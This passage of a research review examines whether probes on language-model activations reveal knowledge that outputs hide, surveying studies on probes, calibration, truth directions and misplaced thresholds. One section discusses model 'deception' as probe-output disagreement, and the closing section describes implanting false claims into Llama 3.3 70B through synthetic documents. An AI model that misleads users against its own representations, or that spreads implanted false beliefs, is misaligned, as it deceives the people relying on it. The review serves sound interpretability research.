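In confabulation, the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, while the probe's prediction is close to even odds. In what Liu and colleagues call deception, both give high-confidence answers, but only the probe's is right. In heterogeneity, queries do better on some questions and probes on others, so the probe has the higher average if it does better on more of them.

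A probe can be more accurate than a query without being confident about any question. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to answers that are right only half the time, while a probe gives 0.55 to answers that are right 55% of the time. The probe is five points more accurate, but only because it has picked up a weak signal. It is also well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often its answers are right.

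Liu and colleagues tested the base models GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three datasets. BoolQ contains yes-no questions from web searches, SciQ contains science exam questions (here with one right and one wrong answer), and CREAK contains true and false assertions. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on the last activation of the final layer. Accuracy on held-out questions is in per cent:

| Dataset | Model | Query | Probe | Both combined |
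|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Probes were more accurate than queries by about one point on BoolQ, three to five on SciQ, and 12 to 21 on CREAK. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, but its queries were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. On BoolQ and SciQ, the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and the two rarely contradicted each other confidently. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and it also had many cases in which the probe was wrong. Each experiment used a single prompt template, and the researchers thought better prompts would probably change the results substantially, especially on CREAK.

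The last column of the table comes from a weighted average of the two probabilities,

*p* = *λ* · *p*(probe) + (1 − *λ*) · *p*(query),

with the weight *λ* chosen on 500 other questions. With *λ* = 0.5, both heterogeneity rows of the first table give 0.70, so the average is right on questions where either method alone would fail. The average beat the probe in four of the six comparisons. The output therefore contains information about the right answer that a linear probe misses, so it is not simply a degraded copy of what the probe reads.

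### Ranking a thousand answers to the same question

A test with one wrong answer per question can miss errors, because a model may reject that answer and still favour a different wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined a model's knowledge of a fact over all plausible answers. For a given way of scoring answers, it is

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

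If a question has two correct and three incorrect answers, there are six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. If one correct answer outscores all three incorrect ones and the other outscores only one, *K* is 4/6, or about 0.67. Knowledge is perfect when *K* = 1. Hidden knowledge exists if a score computed from the activations has a significantly higher average *K* than every score computed from output probabilities.

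*K* resembles AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question. A probe that detected only how hard a question is would give every answer to that question the same score, so it would gain no advantage on *K*.

The study used about 1,700 questions on who someone's spouse is, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label represents a musician. Each question has a single answer that is hard to guess. The study tested post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues generated one answer by choosing the model's most probable token at each step, sampled 1,000 more, and added the correct answer from the dataset if it was missing. Another language model judged which answers were correct, and its accuracy was above 99% in a human check.

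Three scores came from the model's output. The first was the probability of generating the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. The second adjusted that probability for length, since a product shrinks with every extra token. The third was the probability that the model would judge a proposed answer correct when shown it with the question. The internal score came from a linear probe.

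The probe had a higher *K* than all three output scores for every model and every type of question. The gap averaged 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These are relative differences, so a rise in *K* from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. The model's own judgement of an answer was always the best output score. Llama's gap was small because this score came much closer to the probe's than the other two did. Asking a model to judge an answer therefore reveals some of the knowledge that seems hidden when it generates one.

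One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. These are Gemma's scores for six answers:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Model's judgement that it is correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
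| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so by this definition Gemma's knowledge of the fact is perfect. But the probe gives even the best answer a probability below one half, and "Volvo" scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group". *K* can be perfect even if every difference is tiny, because it depends only on the order.

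In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not generated it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when the model also had to give the right answer a probability below 0.01. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because questions about spouses had more than 200 different candidates on average, and a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples may still be possible, since one with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of being missed (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

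A more serious concern is that the probe may have learned partly to recognise clean, complete names. In these cases, the right answer came from the dataset, while the model wrote all the others. The probe's training examples had a similar imbalance. The correct ones matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual text more likely. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the wording would test whether the probe relies on it, but Gekhman and colleagues did not make this comparison.

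The practical gain from the probe was also small. The models' most probable answers were correct 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. The samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, but the probe did not rank one first for almost half of those questions. Adding the dataset's answer to the candidates raised accuracy to 32.0%.

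### The position of the signal in an answer

Gekhman's questions call for short answers, but chatbots often write several sentences. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) looked for the tokens in these longer answers at which a probe best predicts whether the answer is right. They tested base and post-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic and common-sense reasoning.

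"LLMs Know More Than They Show" found that the signal of whether an answer is correct is strongest at the tokens that state the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe on post-trained Mistral had an AUROC of 0.85 at the last of these tokens and 0.71 at the end of the whole response. A probe that reads only the response's last token can therefore underestimate how much information the activations contain.

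The choice of token also matters when measuring the output. A common measure of a model's confidence is the lowest score it gives to any token it writes. Counting only the answer tokens raised this measure's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75 for Mistral on the same questions. For post-trained Llama, the restricted measure reached 0.79 on trivia and 0.89 on arithmetic, compared with 0.83 and 0.95 for the probe. The gap was much wider on questions about gender stereotypes, where the probe reached 0.93 and no output measure exceeded 0.63.

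Some of the signal doesn't depend on the answer the model gives. A probe applied to Mistral at the end of trivia questions, before the model had written anything, already had an AUROC of 0.76. It could only be detecting whether the model was likely to answer correctly. An AUROC across different questions includes this information, while *K* excludes it.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. Accuracy rose on all three datasets they tried. On trivia, it rose by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions, such as those where post-trained Mistral usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one. Choosing the model's most common answer was bound to do badly on that group, because the researchers defined it by the model's frequent errors, but the probe could still pick out the right answer when it was rare.

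The probes transferred poorly between tasks. A probe trained on one dataset usually did better than chance on another, but rarely better than the lowest score among the answer's tokens, which needs no training. Transfer worked best between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of trivia questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several representations of truthfulness for different skills. Much of a probe's advantage may instead come from learning the particular dataset, which would make it unfair to compare the probe with an output score that needs no training.

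### What the labelled examples contribute

A probe learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled answers, while researchers usually query a model without giving it any. The labels can teach the probe things that have little to do with what the model represents as true, such as what a dataset counts as correct or how often each answer is right. A fair test would use the same labels to improve the model's outputs too.

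Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct question-answer pairs. The retrained model's answers were 1.7% less accurate than the original model's probe on BoolQ, but 6.9% more accurate on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK. The probe's advantage was therefore partly due to its training on labelled examples. However, the comparison doesn't show that the original model could have expressed the same information, because retraining changes the model, which may learn to compute answers that it could not compute before.

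Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps between the training and test questions, so the probe could not learn the tested facts from its labels. They trained it on 2,000 questions, and 1,000 gave almost the same result. Most were questions the model could answer, so that the probe would learn to tell right answers to a question from wrong ones, rather than easy questions from hard ones. But they gave the output scores no labelled examples. Including a few in the prompt might have improved the models' judgements, so the 40% gap compares a trained score with untrained ones.

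In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues found that a probe needs far fewer labels. They scored answers along essentially a mass-mean direction, computed from only 50 questions. They tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which they list under the names of the base versions. On school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and the academic test MMLU, this method was up to 32 points more accurate than choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. Using 100 examples did not improve accuracy further. Choosing the layer required additional labels, but the method clearly does not need many thousands.

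The size of this improvement depends on a weak baseline. When a model scores each answer separately, a wrong answer in common words can get a higher probability than a right one in unusual words. On ARC-Challenge, the three smallest models chose correctly only 35% to 44% of the time. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) instead showed post-trained models all the options, asked them to pick one, and compared their answers with those of linear probes trained on each benchmark. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent, followed by the probe's advantage in percentage points.

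| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9 (0.0) | 85.0 (+0.2) |
| MMLU, science and technology | 65.2 (+0.2) | 54.7 (+0.2) |
| MMLU, social sciences | 78.8 (+0.2) | 74.0 (−0.6) |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9 (+2.6) | 58.6 (+3.4) |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 72.3 (−0.3) | 75.7 (0.0) |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 47.8 (+2.5) | 32.6 (+4.1) |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8 (+21.3) | 56.7 (+19.6) |
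| BBQ (stereotypes about age) | 83.2 (+9.3) | 59.9 (+29.3) |

On most of the knowledge questions, the probe had no advantage even though it was trained on labelled data. This is evidence against hidden knowledge on those questions, at least in a form that a linear probe can detect. The large gaps were on TruthfulQA, where wording can reveal the answer, and on questions about stereotypes.

The stereotype questions show how a probe's training labels could create a gap between its answers and the model's. About half of the questions don't give enough information to answer, so the right choice for those is "undetermined". Llama chose it in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38% to 51%. Park and colleagues suggest that models override what they have encoded because they tend to give a definite answer. But a probe trained on these questions can also learn from its labels that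 "undetermined" is often right, information the model was not given.

Another control is to train the same probe on a different model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict whether a particular model would answer a question correctly, based on activations at the end of the question. The models were post-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. If a probe detects something specific to the model whose answers it predicts, it should do better with that model's activations than with another's.

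Ashuach and colleagues tested whether a model's own activations predict the correctness of its answers better than another model's activations do. On the full test sets, they did for only one of the three models on factual questions, and for none on mathematics. The models succeed or fail on the same questions about 80% of the time for facts and 75% for mathematics, so one model's correctness is a good predictor of another's. When the researchers looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and still none on mathematics.

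Their probes predict whether a model will answer correctly, not which answer is true, so the result applies most directly to the signal that Orgad and colleagues found at the end of the question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) similarly argues that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, not truthfulness. Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to a single question, which avoids the problem of shared difficulty. The same control would still be useful there, since a probe on Gemma's activations might rank Llama's candidate answers just as well as a probe on Llama's own.

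### A misplaced threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small post-trained model, a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe had an AUROC of 0.964 when tested on patterns of reasoning that were not in its training data.

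Judged by these two numbers, the model's knowledge looks almost entirely hidden. But a model restricted to two answers chooses between them using their margin,

*m* = score("YES") − score("NO"),

and says "YES" whenever *m* is above zero. Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 4, 5 and 6, and three invalid ones have margins of 1, 2 and 3. The model says "YES" to all six and is right about half, although the margins separate the two groups perfectly. Moving the threshold from 0 to 3.5 makes every answer correct.

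Qwen3-0.6B's error was mostly of this kind. Its margins ranked valid above invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, but they averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. When Villuri and colleagues fitted only a new threshold and tested it on other patterns of reasoning, accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid, did equally well. Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, mainly by shifting the margins to centre on zero.

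The probe's AUROC was still 0.076 higher than the output's, a gap that no choice of threshold can remove. In larger models, the gap shrank to 0.010 (4 billion parameters) and 0.008 (8 billion). The 4-billion-parameter model made 82 errors, and the probe was right on 63.4% of them. The probe therefore captured some information that the output did not use, but not much.

The base version of Qwen3-0.6B also answered "YES" to nearly everything, although its margins had an AUROC of 0.91. The base version of the 4-billion-parameter model was 91.4% accurate without correction. Post-training therefore did not create the misplaced threshold or the ability to rank valid conclusions above invalid ones.

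This could explain some earlier results but not others. It could account for much of the gap on CREAK, where both of Liu's models scored close to 50% when queried, as they would if they gave nearly every assertion the same answer. It cannot explain the average advantage that Burns and colleagues found for CCS, because they had already set the query threshold so that each answer came up half the time. It also cannot explain Gekhman's gap, because *K* depends only on the order of the answers, which does not change when a constant is added to every score.

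Villuri and colleagues also found that the ranking itself could reverse when they used arbitrary letters for the two verdicts, with "B" meaning that the conclusion followed. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.03, an almost completely reversed ranking. This may be relevant to Gekhman's result, because Gekhman and colleagues also asked models to judge answers with letters, using "A" for correct, and tried only one prompt. The letter prompt gave their best output score, so their models did not reverse the ranking, but a prompt with words could have produced a better score.

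The claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the output goes beyond Villuri's evidence, which comes from artificial logic and navigation tasks and models with at most 8 billion parameters. A clear gap also remained when Qwen3-0.6B had to work out where an ant ended up after two or three moves, with an AUROC of 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe. With four to six moves, both were close to chance, so the probe found little in the activations either.

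Part of the probe's high score in the logic task came from the plausibility of the conclusions alone. A probe given the conclusions without their premises still had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. In another experiment, where the models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, including its length and format, predicted the 4-billion-parameter model's correctness better than a probe on its activations (0.947 against 0.818). Such features may matter less for short factual answers, but Gekhman's and Orgad's results would be stronger if they included the same comparison.

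### Why a gap is not evidence of an intention to mislead

In Liu and colleagues' taxonomy, "deception" means that the probe and the query confidently disagree. They kept the term for consistency with earlier work and did not mean to imply intent. A model that believed one thing and chose to say another would produce this disagreement, but so could other processes. Deception in people also involves a view of what someone else believes, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that models like GPT2-XL and GPT-J do not have one.

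Qwen3-0.6B shows how a large gap can arise without the model selecting falsehoods. It said "YES" to both valid and invalid conclusions. A model that used its knowledge to mislead would have to treat the two differently, whereas a misplaced threshold affects both the same way.

The bus question also has an ordinary explanation. As in Azaria and Mitchell's example of the Moroccan town, the model commits to one token at a time. "B58" is associated with BMW, so "BMW" gets a high probability at the start of the answer. The activation for a full answer such as "Volvo Buses" can still match the question better, and a probe can detect this once the answer is complete.

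Orgad and colleagues suggest, as a more general explanation, that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring truth. They did not test this, but it does not require the model to have any aim beyond predicting text. A difference between two rankings does not show that a model intends to mislead. To show that, researchers would need evidence that the model uses its representation of the truth to select the false answer, and that its choice depends on what the listener would come to believe.

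## Why would training on text prediction produce a truth direction?

Base models learn from text without truth labels, yet probes on their activations can separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a language model to an investor, who may care only about her returns but will do better if her beliefs about companies are accurate. Similarly, a model that tracks what is true may predict the next token better.

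Prediction may not always favour truth. Levinstein and Herrmann cite evolutionary models in which organisms gain an advantage by misperceiving the payoffs of an interaction, and others in which learning from the environment is not worthwhile. Whether a language model benefits from inferring truth depends on whether doing so helps it predict text. For example, it can learn to predict "seven years of bad luck" after a mention of a broken mirror just by memorising the phrase. Two groups of researchers have proposed specific patterns in text that a model could predict better if it distinguished true statements from false ones.

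### Reliable and unreliable sources

Text on the web comes from many sources, including public health agencies and conspiracy sites. A model can predict a passage better if it infers what kind of source wrote it. But no source is right about everything, so learning what each one believes would not give a model a general notion of truth. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) proposes that reliable sources have features in common, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could use these features to group reliable sources into a truthful persona.

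In their formal version, each source has parameters *θ* for its beliefs and style, and these depend on a persona *λ*:

*θ* ~ *p*(*θ* | *λ*), text ~ *p*(text | *θ*).

The model's only input is text, so it has to infer everything else, including the persona behind the text. This makes the persona a latent variable, but it describes the source of a statement rather than the statement itself.

If models infer personas, their activations should indicate whether an answer will be true before they write it. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a post-trained version of LLaMA-7B, with questions from TruthfulQA. They trained linear probes on the activations at the end of each prompt to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be true, as judged by another language model. The best probe, at layer 17, had an F1 score of about 65%, averaged over both classes. (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive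 predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it finds.) The probe's accuracy was at most about 70%, while always predicting a false answer would be right roughly 61% of the time.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe detects the question's style or a false assumption in it. The topic alone cannot explain the result, because the probe also did better than chance within five of the six largest categories. The probe may instead detect how hard a question is. Ashuach and colleagues found that one model's activations often predict a second model's errors as well as the second model's own activations do. This would be odd if the signal were a persona that each model had inferred for itself.

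In the second experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca further on 80% of TruthfulQA's questions, with either true or false answers, and tested it on the rest. The questions are factually unrelated, so learning that blood type does not affect personality should not help with a question about the climate. As a control, they trained other copies on ordinary questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO. They also tested all the models on 83 questions about other misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of true answers.

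| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Training on true answers nearly doubled the share of true answers to unseen questions from the same benchmark. Training on a fifth of the questions produced the full improvement, which suggests that training selected a behaviour the model already had. But that behaviour may be a style of answering, because denials are often correct on TruthfulQA, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. On the other misconceptions, the score rose by only five points, within a margin of error of about ten. Training on false answers had a clearer effect there, lowering the score by more than 23 points.

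### Invented arithmetic

Alpaca's post-training makes it unsuitable for testing whether personas come from text prediction. Joshi and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch to predict equations written by invented agents. Each equation used an operator with two possible meanings, and the researchers randomly chose one as the true meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning (addition) and 1 under its false meaning (subtraction). For every operator, truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents used it at most 20% of the time.

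In a comparison condition, each agent was truthful about different operators, so the agents did not form truthful and untruthful groups. Joshi and colleagues trained probes on half of the operators to predict whether the model would give the true answer, and tested them on the other half. The probes did better, and their results varied less, when the agents formed groups.

The groups also affected how the models generalised. In another experiment, four agents appeared in training with only three of the four operators, and the researchers tested what the model predicted for the fourth. With groups, the model gave true answers for the agent that had been truthful about the first three and false answers for the one that had been untruthful. Without groups, its answers followed no clear pattern. It even gave false answers for the most truthful agent, because the agent that resembled it most in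 the training data was untruthful about the fourth operator.

The models computed both answers before choosing one. Just before a model answered, separate probes on its last layer read the true result with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false result with 79% to 96%, depending on the agent. Control probes for the result of an unrelated operation reached at most 48%. Mallen and colleagues similarly found both Alice's answer and Bob's in the activations of their quirky models. Computing both answers may explain why a little further training can change how truthful a model is, since the training would only have to change which answer the model selects.

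These experiments show that prediction training can produce a representation of which group a source belongs to, but not that a model can identify which group is right. Swapping the words "true" and "false" in the description of the two groups would leave the training data unchanged. Joshi and colleagues also gave the model the name of the agent at the start of each equation, whereas a real model must infer the source from the text. They do not know which features real models use to group sources, or whether those features have much to do with truth.

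### True statements keep company with true statements

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler account that does not require reliable sources to share a style. Its truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, the claim that the Earth is flat is more likely than usual to appear after "It's well known that the moon landing was a hoax". A model that represents the first claim it reads as false can therefore assign a higher probability to the second.

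They checked this on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled the factuality of every event mentioned. Of the mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were certainly false. If false mentions occurred independently, two mentions from the same article would both be false in 0.044% of cases. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice that rate.

The labels only approximate whether a statement is false. This style of annotation labels an event "certainly false" if the text presents it as not having happened, so an accurate report that a minister did not resign would contain a "false" event. The clustering may partly reflect articles about events that did not happen.

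To study the incentive by itself, Ravfogel and colleagues created a dataset of four-token sequences, each made up of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability *ρ*, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from a list of *A* attributes. A model can memorise the correct attribute of every subject, but to predict the second attribute well, it also has to infer whether the sequence is true, which it can do by checking whether the first attribute is correct.

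The benefit of inferring this can be calculated. A model's loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that token, measured in bits. Suppose that *A* is large, so random attributes are almost never correct by accident. A model that ignores the first attribute does best by giving the correct second attribute a probability of *ρ* and each of the others (1 − *ρ*)/*A*. Its loss is −log₂ *ρ* on true sequences and log₂ *A* − log₂(1 − *ρ*) on random ones, so its average loss is

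−*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*) + (1 − *ρ*) log₂ *A*.

A model that knows which kind of sequence it is reading has no loss on true sequences. On random ones, it can only spread its probability evenly, which gives a loss of log₂ *A*. Its average loss is (1 − *ρ*) log₂ *A*, so inferring truth saves

*H*₂(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*).

The saving is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *ρ*. For *ρ* = 0.8, it is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 0.72 bits. It peaks at 1 bit when *ρ* = 0.5 and falls to 0.08 bits at *ρ* = 0.99. Inferring truth therefore helps most when a text is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable.

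The calculation assumes that the two attributes are always both correct or both random. In the news articles, the link between mentions was much weaker. With 2.09% of mentions false, a perfect link would mean that knowing whether one mention is false saves 0.15 bits in predicting whether another is. At the frequencies Ravfogel and colleagues report, it saves only about 0.0003 bits. The evidence would add up over a long text, and claims on the wider web may cluster more strongly than events in the news. But the news data alone imply that tracking truth would improve prediction very little.

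### How a single layer can separate true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a model with one attention layer on this data and examined its weights. In their simplest version, the attention step averages contributions from all the tokens so far. The model had learned contributions that cancel when a subject and its attribute match. Write **in**(*t*) for the vector that represents token *t* as an input and **out**(*t*) for the vector that raises the probability of *t* as an output. With every strength set to 1, "France" and "Paris" contribute

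France: **out**(Paris) − **in**(France)

Paris: **in**(France) − **out**(Paris).

The first contribution contains the model's prediction for France, and the second contains the observed attribute with the opposite sign. For a true pair, they add up to zero. For the false pair "France, Rome", Rome contributes **in**(Italy) − **out**(Rome), so the sum is

**out**(Paris) − **in**(France) + **in**(Italy) − **out**(Rome).

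Nothing cancels, so the activation is longer after a false pair than after a true one.

No linear probe can detect this difference directly. The true pairs "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" together have the same four contributions as the false pairs "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", so any weighted sum of the activation's components has the same total for the true pairs as for the false ones. A linear probe therefore cannot score both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

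The model's normalisation step, which divides each activation by its length, makes true and false pairs linearly separable. At the attribute, the activation also contains a vector for the token itself and one for its position in the sequence, both of length 1. The attention step adds half of the sum above, since it averages over two tokens. The vectors are all perpendicular, so the squared length is 1 + 1 = 2 for a true pair and 1 + 1 + 4 × (1/2)² = 3 for a false one. Dividing by the length changes the position component from 1 to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true pairs and to 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones. A probe that reads only this component, with a threshold of 0.64, classifies every pair correctly.

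Normalisation also helps the model predict the second attribute. After a true pair, the activation is shorter, so normalisation magnifies the model's memorised answer for the second subject more and raises that answer's probability. After a false pair, it magnifies the answer less, and the model spreads probability more widely. In this model, the truth direction is a by-product of a mechanism that adjusts confidence.

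### Memorisation first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer model in which all the weights could change, including those that control attention. They used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and *ρ* = 0.99. The model memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches. At this stage, it gave the memorised answer a probability close to 1 even in random sequences, where that answer was usually wrong.

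A linear probe could separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 training batches, or roughly a million examples. The separation appeared abruptly, at about the same time as the model began to lower the probability of the memorised answer after a false pair. This timing fits the proposed mechanism, because a model cannot check an attribute against an answer it has not memorised. As in the simpler model, the separation appeared only after the model's normalisation step.

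The separation took longer to emerge when a larger share of the sequences were true, but it still emerged at *ρ* = 0.999, where inferring truth saves only about 0.01 bits. At *ρ* = 1, where every training sequence was true, the simple model still learned a truth direction, but the fully trained model did not.

The difference comes from attention. The simple model has to average over all the tokens, so the cancelling contributions can form whether or not they are useful. The fully trained model can learn to attend only to the second subject. If every sequence is true, also attending to the first pair would not improve its predictions, since *H*₂(1) = 0. This behaviour supports the idea that a model represents truth only when doing so helps prediction.

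Ravfogel and colleagues trained larger transformers, with two to nine layers, on short English sentences that paired true statements with other true statements and false statements with other false ones. These models behaved similarly, memorising the facts quickly and separating true from false later. Each model learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment does not show whether different kinds of fact would share a direction.

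### Signs of the mechanism in pretrained models

Ordinary language models have many more layers and learn from far more varied text, so Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the hypothesis on the base model Llama-3-8B, using sentences about which language a person speaks. Before the sentence the model had to complete, they placed either true or false sentences of the same kind. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones.

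They also steered the model by adding three times the mass-mean direction at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer even after false sentences, partly reversing the effect of those sentences. The model's later computations therefore depend on something along that direction.

Both results fit the co-occurrence hypothesis, but a model might also become less confident after any surprising text, and a false sentence about someone's language is usually surprising. Comparing false sentences with true but unexpected ones would help separate the two explanations, but Ravfogel and colleagues did not make this comparison.

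Their test of Pythia-6.9B bears more directly on the origin of truth directions. EleutherAI, which trained this base model, released copies from many points during training. For each copy, Ravfogel and colleagues measured how many facts it could complete and how much more uncertain its predictions were after false statements than after true ones. They also trained a probe to tell whether the surrounding statements were true. The table shows some of their results.

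| Training step | Facts completed correctly (%) | Extra uncertainty after false statements (entropy) | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2 | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 65.5 | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2 | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 100,000 | 83.5 | 0.479 | 0.818 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.518 | 0.831 |

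The probe did no better than guessing at the start of training and reached an AUROC of 0.83 by the end. Pythia had no post-training, so text prediction alone produced whatever the probe detects. The measurements are noisy, since the probe scored 0.383 on the untrained model when guessing would score 0.5, but the overall upward trend is clear.

In Pythia, memorisation and the probe's AUROC rose together, without the long delay seen in the small models. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where it develops gradually over many layers. The Pythia results therefore support the claim that a truth-like signal emerges during pretraining, but not the specific circuit.

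The results also leave open what the signal represents. As a model learns more facts, it gets better at recognising familiar statements, so a probe that detected familiarity could improve in the same way.

### When most of the text is wrong

In Ravfogel's theory, the true attribute of a subject is the one that appears with it most often in the training data. False attributes are random, so no particular falsehood is common. But real misconceptions can be common, because many people make the same mistake.

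If most texts say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model will memorise "arthritis" as the answer. The circuit compares each statement with the memorised answer, so only the misconception will cancel, and the resulting direction will classify it as true. The theory can explain why models have a direction that separates true from false on simple facts, but it predicts that this direction will fail on the falsehoods models are most likely to imitate.

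For the direction to side with the truth, something in the text has to link the correct minority view to other accurate statements. Suppose that 100 texts mention knuckle cracking, divided as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Other claims in the text | Says it causes arthritis | Says it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly accurate | 12 | 18 |
| Mostly inaccurate | 68 | 2 |

The misconception appears in 80 of the texts, but 60% of the otherwise accurate ones reject it. A model could predict better by giving the correct answer a higher probability after accurate statements. A direction that tracked which claims appear alongside accurate ones would classify the misconception as false. This explanation combines co-occurrence with Joshi's idea of reliable sources.

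It would not work for every misconception. If 24 of the 30 accurate texts repeated the myth, the model's best prediction would be the myth, even in a text that was otherwise accurate. Many myths are probably like this, since people who are right about most things still believe some of them.

Text also contains more direct clues, such as the "true" and "false" labels on fact-checking sites. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a model could use these labels to group other statements. A false claim may also conflict with other facts that the model has learned. Ravfogel and colleagues leave such logical links out of their data, although they note that real text is full of them. It is unknown whether true answers are easier to compute than false ones, but if they are, this could favour them further. A model cannot learn a correct answer from text prediction if no text contains or implies it.

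Neither group trained a model on data in which a single false claim appeared more often than the true one. An experiment could use such data and vary how often the true claim appears among other accurate statements. This would show when, if ever, a truth direction favors the true claim over the more common false one.

### Training models on false documents

Researchers have tested something similar by training existing models on documents that assert false claims. *Believe It or Not* used a language model to write 40,000 documents for each claim, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web texts and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to predict the combined text. The experiment shows how further training on text prediction changes where a claim falls along the model's truth direction. It cannot show what produced that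 direction, because the model had already been post-trained.

The researchers implanted 24 claims of four kinds:

- Events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.
- Earlier events that contradict the training data but are conceivable, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022.
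- Subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
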